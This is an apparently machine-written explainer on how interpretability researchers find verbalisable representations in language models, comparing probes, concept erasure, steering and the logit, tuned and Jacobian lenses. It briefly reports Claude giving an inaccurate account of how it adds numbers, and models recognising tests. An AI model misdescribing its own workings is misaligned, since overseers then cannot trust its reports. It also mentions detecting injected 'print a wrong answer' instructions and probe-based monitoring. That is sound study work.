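# Finding the internal representations a neural network can put into words: gradient-based methods compared with probing

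## What it means for a representation to be encoded, used or verbalisable

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns the input text into a prediction through many stages of arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers study these stages to work out what the numbers represent. They have found many kinds of information, from the part of speech of the current word to signs that the model has recognised a conversation as a test. Only a fraction of it ever appears in what the model writes. Asking the model about the rest is unreliable, because its account of its own workings is sometimes made up.

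The model can nevertheless put some of these internal states into words. The term "verbalisable representation", in this sense, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in July 2026. Finding such representations requires some knowledge of where a model stores information.

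### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token position it keeps a vector, an ordered list of usually several thousand numbers, called the *residual stream*. At the start, this vector holds little more than the identity of the token at that position. It then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Part of each layer, the attention mechanism, brings in information from earlier positions. The rest of the layer works on one position at a time. Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, what an early layer adds tends to remain until a later one cancels it. An *activation* is the value of the vector at one layer and position, on one input.

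After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the *unembedding* $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies its row by the rescaled vector, entry by entry, and sums the results. It then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. At the final layer, each token therefore has a known direction that raises its score. Earlier layers don't come with such directions, and the methods for reading them differ mainly in how they choose a direction for each token.

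Researchers usually describe concepts in these vectors as directions. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a feature, the basic unit of what a network represents, as a direction in activation space. The further an activation extends along the direction for "spider", the more strongly the model represents spiders at that point. Individual numbers in the vector don't reliably correspond to single concepts, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

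A common explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model stores more concept directions than its vectors have dimensions. For example, only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, but three fit if they are 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is active, a reading along its direction gives 1 and readings along the other two give −0.5, so the right concept still stands out. If all three are equally active, they cancel to zero and none of them can be read. Superposition therefore depends on few concepts being active at a time, and even then some interference remains. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that barely overlap. Gurnee and colleagues suppose that the verbalisable directions are a small part of those the model stores, and that most of what it represents lies outside them.

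### Four properties that come apart

A model *encodes* a piece of information if someone can recover it from the model's activations. The model *uses* the information if changing it in the activations changes what the model computes next. The information is *verbalisable* if the model holds it in a form it could report if asked. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the July paper, describes verbalisable information as what Claude could talk about, whether or not it is doing so now. The model has *verbalised* the information once it has said it.

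An activation with thousands of entries will support many accidental readings, so "recover" needs a stricter definition. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of causal judgements that models encode but fail to express, requires a simple linear readout to recover the right answer, and to recover the opposite answer when the researchers reverse the direction of cause in a closely matched item. A sham readout and a random direction must do no better than chance. Passing this test does not show that the model uses the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same point from neuroscience, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people will categorise it.

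A model can encode a conversation partner's expertise before using it. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had Llama-3.3-70B Instruct, an open model with 80 layers, play both sides of 28 conversations about planning a study. The characters ranged from high-school student to professor and never stated a credential. At layer 8, a linear classifier identified the partner's level with 79% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. The researchers then paired conversations that differed only in one participant's expertise, and added the difference between the two activations to one of them. At layer 8, this moved a readout at the last layer by about 1% of the distance between the two conversations. At layer 36, it moved the readout by 86%. The layer-8 result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model acts on expertise from the layer where it is easiest to read. The layer-36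 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a change made later has fewer layers in which to fade. Both results come from one model and a small synthetic set of dialogues.

It is harder to show that a model does not use a representation than to show that it can perform well without it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the latest one still open. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. Further interventions indicated that the depth and distance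 directions help determine where attention goes, so the model probably uses them even though it can perform well without them.

A model can also use information that probes recover poorly, so a poor probe result is weak evidence that the information is unused. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count objects. They copied one object's middle-layer activation from a two-object picture to the same place in a picture that contained only that object. The model's count went from 1 to 2, although probes could recover the count only poorly from such activations. In the final layers, the probes passed 90% accuracy, but copying the activation had no effect.

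Whether a model uses a representation can also depend on the question. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found that when a text describes Alice and then Bob, the open model Qwen3-32B's activations at Bob's tokens encode Alice's traits as well as Bob's. The model uses this second copy of Alice's traits to work out who came after her, but not to answer whether anyone in the story is tall, even though the copy contains the answer.

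In arithmetic, models can use representations that have no name. According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic’s Claude Thinks*, a secondary account of Anthropic's research, Claude adds numbers along parallel paths, one of which works out only the last digit. When a user asks how it got the sum, it describes carrying the one, the method taught in school. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that Llama 3.1 8B adds by manipulating circular representations of numbers, a format for which there is no obvious word.

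A case from Gurnee and colleagues complicates the phrase "could report if asked". When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of fixed width, it breaks its own lines at about the right column, so it must be keeping track of their length. Yet the Jacobian lens, the researchers' method for reading words from the model's activations, finds no numbers there. If they ask for the length of a line, the lens finds numbers at many positions in the prompt, and the model answers. The question seems to bring the count into a reportable form. "Verbalisable" is therefore best applied to a representation at a particular moment, because a fact that the model could report after a question need not be in that form before it. The evidence that the count was absent comes from the lens, which would give the same result if the count were present in a form it cannot detect.

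A model can also represent a concept that it could put into words but never does. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence, but partway through the word "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange" across a range of layers.

None of these distinctions is visible in a transcript. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that if a hint changes a model's answer but the model's explanation omits it, the computation behind the explanation may not have used the hint at all, or may have used it without naming it. A correct self-description is not conclusive evidence of introspection either. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a report as introspection only if it depends causally on the state it describes, and gives the example of a model that fails this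 test because it calls itself a transformer only as a result of training, without inspecting its own architecture.

### The spider prompt

One prompt brings these questions together in a few words:

> The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is

The continuation is "8". A natural way to reach it is to work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. In the literature, "spider" is called an *intermediate concept* because the model must work it out to answer, but it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A model could in principle have learned a direct link from web-spinning to the number eight, so it matters whether the word can be found inside the model, though finding it doesn't show that the model used it to answer. Gurnee and colleagues used the prompt on Sonnet 4.5, and *J-Space* (2026), an introductory article on the AI platform Hugging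 Face, tries a variant on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google.

A researcher using a *linear probe* would first collect other texts, some that imply a spider without naming it and some that imply a different animal. She would fit a direction that separates the labelled activations of the two groups, then check whether the activation on this prompt falls on the spider side. She has to think of spiders before she can test for them. If the probe succeeds, she has shown that the model encodes the concept.

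She needs no labels for the *logit lens*. She applies the unembedding to an activation from a middle layer, as though it had come from the last layer, and looks for "spider" among the highest-scoring tokens. The *tuned lens* adds a correction at each layer, trained to bring the result closer to the model's final prediction. That prediction is "8" here, so the correction may favour "8" over "spider", the intermediate step that leads to it.

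Gradient-based methods start from the effect of an activation on the model's output. To use the Jacobian lens, a researcher calculates which direction of change in a middle-layer activation would make the model more likely to say "spider" now or later, on average over many unrelated texts. The researcher then measures how much of that direction is present in the activation on the prompt being studied.

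All of these are ways of observing the model. To find out whether the answer depends on "spider", a researcher has to intervene by removing the concept or replacing it with another. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to "6".

### What a Jacobian measures

A *Jacobian* is a table of rates of change. It records how much each output of a function moves when each input moves a little. Take a function that turns two numbers, $a$ and $b$, into two others:

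$$y_1 = ab, \qquad y_2 = a + 3b.$$

At $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ the outputs are 2 and 5. For a small increase in $a$, both outputs rise by the same amount as $a$ does. For a small increase in $b$, $y_1$ rises twice as much as $b$ and $y_2$ three times as much. With a row for each output and a column for each input, the Jacobian at this point is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the table by a proposed change in the inputs predicts the change in the outputs. If $a$ and $b$ both rise by 0.1, the prediction is that $y_1$ rises by 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 and $y_2$ by 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The outputs actually become 2.31 and 5.4, so the prediction for $y_1$ is off by 0.01. If both inputs rise by 1, the predicted rise in $y_1$ is 3 and the true rise is 4. The table also depends on the starting point. At $a = 5$ and $b = 1$, the top-right entry is 5 instead of 2. Each row gives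 the rates for one output and is called the *gradient* of that output.

In a language model, the inputs are the thousands of numbers in an activation at some layer, and the outputs are the numbers in the final residual stream, at the same position or a later one. Multiplying the Jacobian by the unembedding converts effects on the final residual stream into changes in every token's score, leaving aside the rescaling step. As in the small example, the result holds only for small changes and differs from one text to the next. The Jacobian lens averages across texts in the hope of isolating the activation's general tendency to make the model say a word.

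Fitting a probe shows what a researcher can predict from an activation, while computing a gradient shows how changing the activation would affect the output. Suppose that an activation has just two coordinates, that both equal 1 when a text implies a spider and 0 when it does not, and that the later layers set the score for "spider" to three times the first coordinate. A probe that looks only at the second coordinate will detect spiders without error, but the gradient of the score is (3, 0), which shows that changing that coordinate has no effect on the score. The gradient is also (3, 0) on a text about tax law, where the model represents no spider. It gives the direction in which a change would affect the score, but the researcher still has to look at the activation to learn whether the model represents a spider.

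## Linear probes and the gap between decoding and use

The probe in that example detects spiders from a coordinate that the later layers don't use. Fitting the probe wouldn't reveal this problem, because it involves only activations and labels, not the model's output.

### Building a probe

To build a probe for "spider", a researcher might collect a thousand texts that imply a spider and a thousand that imply some other animal. She runs the model on each text and saves the activation $h$ at one layer and one position, often the last token. She gives each activation a label $y$, 1 for spiders and 0 for other animals. She sets some texts aside for testing and checks that none is a near copy of a text used for fitting.

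The most common way to fit a probe is logistic regression, which models the probability of a spider as

$$P(y = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Here $w$ has one weight for each entry of the activation, and $b$ is a constant. An optimiser adjusts both until the formula gives the correct labels as high a probability as possible. The vector $w$ is the probe's direction. Researchers who combine it with gradients call it a concept activation vector.

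A simpler way is to average the activations in each group and take the difference, $w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. This needs no optimisation and works with few examples, but it ignores correlations between coordinates, which a "whitened" probe corrects for. Logistic regression can use any combination of coordinates that separates the two groups, which often makes it more accurate but also more likely to pick up an incidental difference between them.

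The researcher then tests the probe on the texts she set aside. Besides accuracy, a common measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen spider text higher than a randomly chosen text about another animal. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

The name "probe" for such classifiers goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio fitted a probe at every layer of several networks that sort images into categories. They compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without affecting what they measure. In one of the networks, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell at almost every layer, from 99% at the input to 31% near the output.

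This improvement can't come from new information about the photograph, because each layer computes its values from the previous layer's. Alain and Bengio concluded that a network's layers put information into a more usable form. They also found that this doesn't always require training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random.

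### What a high score leaves open

A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the property. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe distinguished two kinds of problem equally well at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. Vocabulary was enough to tell them apart, since one kind used words such as "left" and "forward" and the other used words such as "True" and "and". Interventions pointed to a hub at layer 5, but the probe's scores did not single out that layer.

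A probe can also learn the task from its labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a probe's score could come from this. They trained probes to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word, using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then built a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

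A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer, which can represent curved boundaries, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so its real-task score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

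*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as inconclusive because it leaves open whether the probe used the intended property. Even this reading assumes that accuracy on a control task, where the tags are random, depends only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption because its own method reached 74% on a control task, although other tests had indicated that the method was highly selective. A probe can do the control task using only the word's identity, which a model may store in a form the probe can easily use.

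A more basic objection comes from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If probing is meant to measure how much information a representation $R$ contains about a property $T$, they argue, the natural quantity is mutual information:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's prediction loss can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so any probe gives a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the property. The most accurate probe gives the tightest bound, so on this view there is no reason to prefer a simple one.

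But the mutual information between a representation and a property is of little use for studying a network. The representation is a function of the sentence, so it can't contain more information about the property than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different representations, which is almost certain with vectors of real numbers, a strong enough decoder could recover the sentence, so the representation doesn't contain less information either. The mutual information is then the same for the model's representations as for the raw text, and it would also be the same for an untrained network that kept sentences distinct.

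Layers differ in how easily a decoder can extract the property, and any measure of ease depends on the decoder. One reason to choose a linear decoder is that transformer layers begin by multiplying the residual stream by matrices, so a linear probe roughly approximates what a later layer could extract in one step. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes another measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that has to memorise its answers needs more bits.

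Recent studies tend to use several controls together. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), which tests whether language models represent geometric constraints in technical drawings, compares its probes with probes fitted to shuffled labels, to a network with random weights and to the input alone. These comparisons can show that training made a property easier to decode, but not that the model uses it, so the study also includes interventions.

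### Removing what a probe finds

One way to test for use is to remove the property and see whether the model gets worse. If $w$ is a probe direction of length 1, subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it,

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w,$$

makes the probe's reading zero for every text. One removal is seldom enough. In the example with two identical coordinates, deleting one would leave the other, and a new probe would find it. *Null It Out* (2020) therefore introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another to what remains, and continues until no linear probe does much better than guessing.

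Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test what BERT, Google's 2018 language model, relies on to predict words. They removed a grammatical property from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Because any damage to an activation can reduce accuracy, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They then gave the model the correct grammatical labels and retrained its output step. If accuracy recovered, the missing grammatical information could account for the loss.

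In their main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict and was right 94% of the time. Removing information about fine-grained parts of speech, such as "plural noun", reduced its accuracy to 12%, while removing random directions reduced it to 56%. For the labels of named entities, such as people and places, the corresponding figures were 83% and 93%. A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information slightly improved word prediction.

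Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy for a property and the effect of removing that property, though they studied only six properties. The phrase-boundary result also depends on the setting. When they hid the word from BERT, as in its training, removing information about where phrases end lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. The result for dependency relations, the grammatical links between words, is hard to interpret because INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random ones was almost as harmful.

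Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on other features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The random-direction control doesn't address this problem.

For example, suppose that the first coordinate of an activation represents the concept and the second represents something else that the model needs for its task. Texts with the concept lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and texts without it at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of the first coordinate identifies the concept perfectly. But a classifier trained to leave the widest possible gap between the groups will weight both coordinates equally. Every point is then 1.41 from the boundary, whereas the nearest points would be only 1 away if the classifier used the first coordinate alone. Removing the classifier's direction moves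 (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0), (3, −1) to (2, −2), and (−3, 1) to (−2, 2). The concept is still readable in half the texts, and the task coordinate is erased in the other half. A model that used only the task coordinate would now fail on those texts, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it had used the concept. Random directions in a large space would mostly miss the task coordinate, so removing them as a control would do little damage and would seem to confirm the wrong conclusion.

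Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained models. They trained text classifiers on examples in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP should not have affected this classifier's accuracy, but it reduced it to chance at every level of correlation between negation and contradiction that they tested, except zero.

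### More precise erasure

Part of the problem comes from INLP's classifier. Removing the difference between the class means instead, which is (4, 0) in the example above, leaves the task coordinate unchanged. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this method, called *mean projection*, by removing gender from word representations. A single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relations between words less.

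The theory behind this came with *LEACE* (2023), which proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. One half of the proof is short. For the usual convex losses, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's mean. If the means coincide, the classifier can do no better than if every activation were identical. The method that gives the paper its name makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. For two classes, the formula reduces to

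$$h' = h - \frac{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d}\; d,$$

where $d$ is the difference between the class means, $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. The fraction estimates how far the activation lies towards one of the classes, and the formula subtracts that much of $d$.

LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information readable. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses this information. Erasing it did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

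*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats part of the original BERT experiment with all three methods. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy in per cent after each removal, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets. Accuracy before removal was 94%.

| Property removed | INLP, original | INLP, rerun | Mean projection | LEACE |
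|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relations | 7 (12) | 9 (5) | 79 (94) | 87 (94) |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 12 (56) | 15 (5) | 65 (94) | 71 (94) |
| Coarse parts of speech | 62 (90) | 73 (90) | 87 (94) | 90 (94) |

In the rerun, INLP failed the random-direction control for two of the three properties. With the more precise methods, removing the property always hurt performance more than removing random directions. The case that BERT uses this information is therefore stronger now, although the estimated effect is much smaller.

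The effect of erasing a concept on a model's predictions depends on the method, even among methods that guarantee erasure. *LEACE* reports erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure had no effect. An older method with the same guarantee raised the error to 3.24.

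LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and the later layers of a network are not linear. To equalise the class means, LEACE must also change any feature whose average differs between the classes, including features the model needs for other reasons. It therefore can't separate a concept from everything that correlates with it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE can also erase too little, because it equalises the means over the whole dataset rather than within each class of the task. For example, gender could remain readable among nurses and among surgeons if the differences within the two groups cancelled out over the whole dataset.

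### Pushing along a probe's direction

A second test, *steering*, adds the probe's direction to an activation and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Xun (2026) used it in *Lagged Coupling* to study when in training a readable direction starts to affect behaviour. The study covers six models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, from Pythia, an open model family with published training snapshots. It uses eight snapshots of each model, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, and four families of tasks with controlled answer formats.

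In each case, Xun measured the AUROC of a logistic probe and the AUROC of the model's own answer score, which is the score of the correct token minus that of the highest-scoring alternative. Xun also measured how much adding the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, changed the answer score, compared with adding random directions of the same length.

The probes' AUROC was at least 0.99 at every size from the first snapshot. The largest model's own answers improved much more slowly, from 0.52 to 0.91. Steering had almost no effect. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and snapshot, the result was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions in 48. In four of the five exceptions, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering made the answer score worse. In the fifth, the largest model at step 8,000, steering improved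 the score, but the improvement had disappeared by step 16,000.

These directions never became reliably causal, so the data show a gap between decoding and use more clearly than the delay implied by the study's subtitle, which says that representations become readable "before they become causal". The edit was also small, and its largest effect anywhere was smaller than the measurement noise for the two largest models. Xun answers that stronger edits within the tested range had no more effect. A probe score of 0.99 so early in training may also mean that the variable was easy to read from the prompt. A replication on two sizes of OLMo-2, another open family, gave results in the same direction, but under the rules Xun fixed in advance, it could count only as weak support.

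Larger edits gave a different result in the same family of models. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia models lists that paired names with tasks, then asked which task belonged to one of the names. When the model's answer differed from the probe's, they pushed the activation away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, with an edit half as long as the activation. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this corrected 3 of 324 errors at step 1,000 and 174 of 271 at step 143,000. Random edits of the same length corrected 5 errors at the earlier step and 21 at the later one.

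At step 8,000, pushing towards the probe's answer corrected 56 of 298 errors, while pushing towards the true answer corrected 239. The two edits are identical when the probe is right, so the whole difference comes from cases where it was wrong. The model already responded to steering at a stage when the probe was often wrong, which counts against a general rule that representations become readable before they become steerable. However, such a large push might produce an effect that plays no part in the model's normal computation, so Ravulapalli and Chadha do not conclude that the unmodified model uses the direction.

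A failure to steer is not conclusive either. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe perfectly separated true statements from false ones, but small edits of up to 8.6% of the typical activation length along its direction had no consistent effect. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, the probe's confidence on a question did not correlate with the effect of steering (r = −0.002), yet erasing the concept reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The study's explanation is that the direction overlaps with others that the model needs for answering.

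A probe's direction can also mix parts that the model uses with parts that it ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a *sparse autoencoder* to break down a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned directions, called features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the gradient linked them to the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

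Removing features that ranked high on both the probe and gradient lists changed between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on the number removed. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only on the probe list changed about 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. This difference is partly expected, because the gradient ranking selects features for their influence on the answer. When the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the difference shrank to 12% for features high on both lists and 8.5% for those high only on the probe list. The low overlap between the lists is the more useful finding for anyone who hopes to learn what a model uses by inspecting a probe's weights.

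### Where probes are the better tool

Probes take little compute to fit and use. The researcher runs the model once on each text and can fit any number of probes to the saved activations without calculating a gradient through the model. Fitting a logistic probe is also a convex problem, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Once the probe is fitted, each reading takes one multiplication per entry of the activation.

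Decoding may be enough for monitoring. Xun argues that a direction can be a good sensor even if it is useless for control. An alarm based on a probe can work even if the model doesn't use that exact direction, as long as the direction's association with what the probe is meant to detect holds in new situations. A probe that has learned the vocabulary of its training examples will fail when the vocabulary changes.

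Probes can also target any property for which someone can label examples. Methods that read activations as vocabulary tokens return words, but many properties, such as a conversation partner's level of expertise or the position of a phrase boundary, have no single word. Some of these properties matter to the model even when it is not about to mention them. LLaMA's predictions become much worse without part-of-speech information, even in texts where a word like "noun" would never come next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracks line lengths without any number appearing in the Jacobian lens, and a probe trained on line length would be a natural test of this case.

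Sometimes a probe recovers an answer that the model fails to give, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* found for the direction of cause and effect. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested sentences in which the reader must work out who is to act, such as "Ann promised Bob to leave". In a model with 14 billion parameters, a probe identified the right person every time, while the model answered correctly 79% of the time. Part of that gap could come from what the probe learned from its labels, so the researchers also took a reading with the model's own output matrix, which they didn't have to train. This reading matched the model's 79%.

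## The logit lens and the tuned lens

Applying a model's own output matrix to its activations, with nothing to train, is also the idea behind the *logit lens*. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post about OpenAI's GPT-2. The logit lens skips the remaining layers and goes straight to the model's output step:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell).$$

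Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and norm is the model's final rescaling.

In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the top tokens in the earliest layers were often nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, then good guesses, often long before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", one intermediate guess was "oreceptor", as in "autoreceptor". Later layers gave "oregressive", as in "autoregressive".

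### Why early layers are harder to read

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the current activation plus everything the remaining layers add. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that the logit lens sets those additions to zero. This approximation is reasonable near the end of the network, where few additions remain, but in an early layer it leaves out most of the computation.

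The layers may also use different coordinates. Suppose the unembedding rows for "spider" and "8" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but a middle layer represents a spider as (0, 1). At that layer, the logit lens would rank "8" first, even though the activation represents a spider. If the next layer adds (1, −1), the activation becomes (1, 0) and "spider" gets the highest score.

A network could rotate its activations like this at every layer and still do the same computation as GPT-2. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons GPT-2 mostly keeps one set of coordinates across its layers. The first is that a layer that adds to a vector can easily leave most of it unchanged. The second is that *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights during training, favours many small changes over a few large ones.

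These tendencies are weaker in some other models. Belrose and colleagues got nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token. The logit lens also favoured certain tokens whatever the text. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For comparison, the average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits, although Pythia 12B is 75 times larger.

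### Training a correction

The *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues proposed as a remedy, transforms the activation before decoding it:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$. The matrix can undo a change of coordinates, such as the one that turned "spider" into "8" above. The vector makes up for what the remaining layers add on average. Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ as zero, which is the logit lens, and then adjusts both to minimise the average of

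$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

over many texts. Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the model finally gives to token $v$, and $q_\ell(v)$ is the probability according to the lens. The model itself does not change. Training a full set of lenses took Belrose and colleagues less than an hour on eight GPUs, and the lenses predicted the next token better than the logit lens in models of up to 20 billion parameters.

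Larger models need much larger matrices, because the number of entries grows with the square of the activation's length. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) restrict each matrix to the identity plus a correction with far fewer parameters. This allowed them to train 482 lenses for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.3, covering the outputs of individual components as well as the residual stream. Their lenses for GPT-2 Small had a sixth of the usual number of weights and an average KL divergence of 0.60, compared with 0.54 for full matrices. The earliest layers had the highest divergence even with full matrices, so training only partly solves the problem there.

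### Why the tuned lens can skip a step

The training objective rewards the tuned lens for predicting the model's answer. The only part of the KL divergence that depends on the lens is $-\sum_v p(v)\log q_\ell(v)$. Suppose the model's final output on the spider prompt gives "8" a probability of 0.9 and "spider" 0.01. If the lens gives 0.6 to "spider" and 0.3 to "8", these two tokens contribute 1.09 to the loss, using natural logarithms. If it instead gives 0.3 to "spider" and 0.6 to "8", they contribute 0.47. Training therefore favours "8", even at a layer where the model has computed only that the animal is a spider.

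One prompt does not determine the lens, since the same matrix has to serve every text. But the argument also holds on average. If the lens could be any function of the activation, the loss would be lowest at

$$q_\ell(v \mid h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p(v) \mid h_\ell = h\,\right],$$

the model's average final prediction over all texts that produce the activation $h$. This is a forecast of the next token. "Spider" would rank high only if the model usually went on to say "spider" from that state.

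A tuned lens can only approximate this forecast, because its correction is a matrix and a constant. It might still output the answer before the model has computed it. If the direction for "legs" raises the scores of small numbers and the direction for "spider" raises the score of "8", their sum could make "8" the lens's top prediction before any layer has combined the two facts. Belrose and colleagues argue that training the lens on the model's own predictions, rather than on correct answers, doesn't reward it for learning more than the model has learned, but this training doesn't prevent the lens from producing the model's answer too early.

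Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens does tend to "skip ahead" on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, and they consider it less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting such steps. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used the logit lens to read intermediate results while models processed meaningless filler tokens. It predicts a tuned lens would, if anything, bias the readings towards the final output.

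The same tendency helps a researcher who wants to know when a model settles on its answer. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to follow Pythia 12B's predictions through the layers on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an inserted instruction to print a wrong answer. An anomaly detector trained on normal prompts recognised the altered ones almost perfectly on five tasks, and using the logit lens instead gave worse results on most. However, a simpler detector that used the activations of one middle layer did as well or better on eight of the nine tasks.

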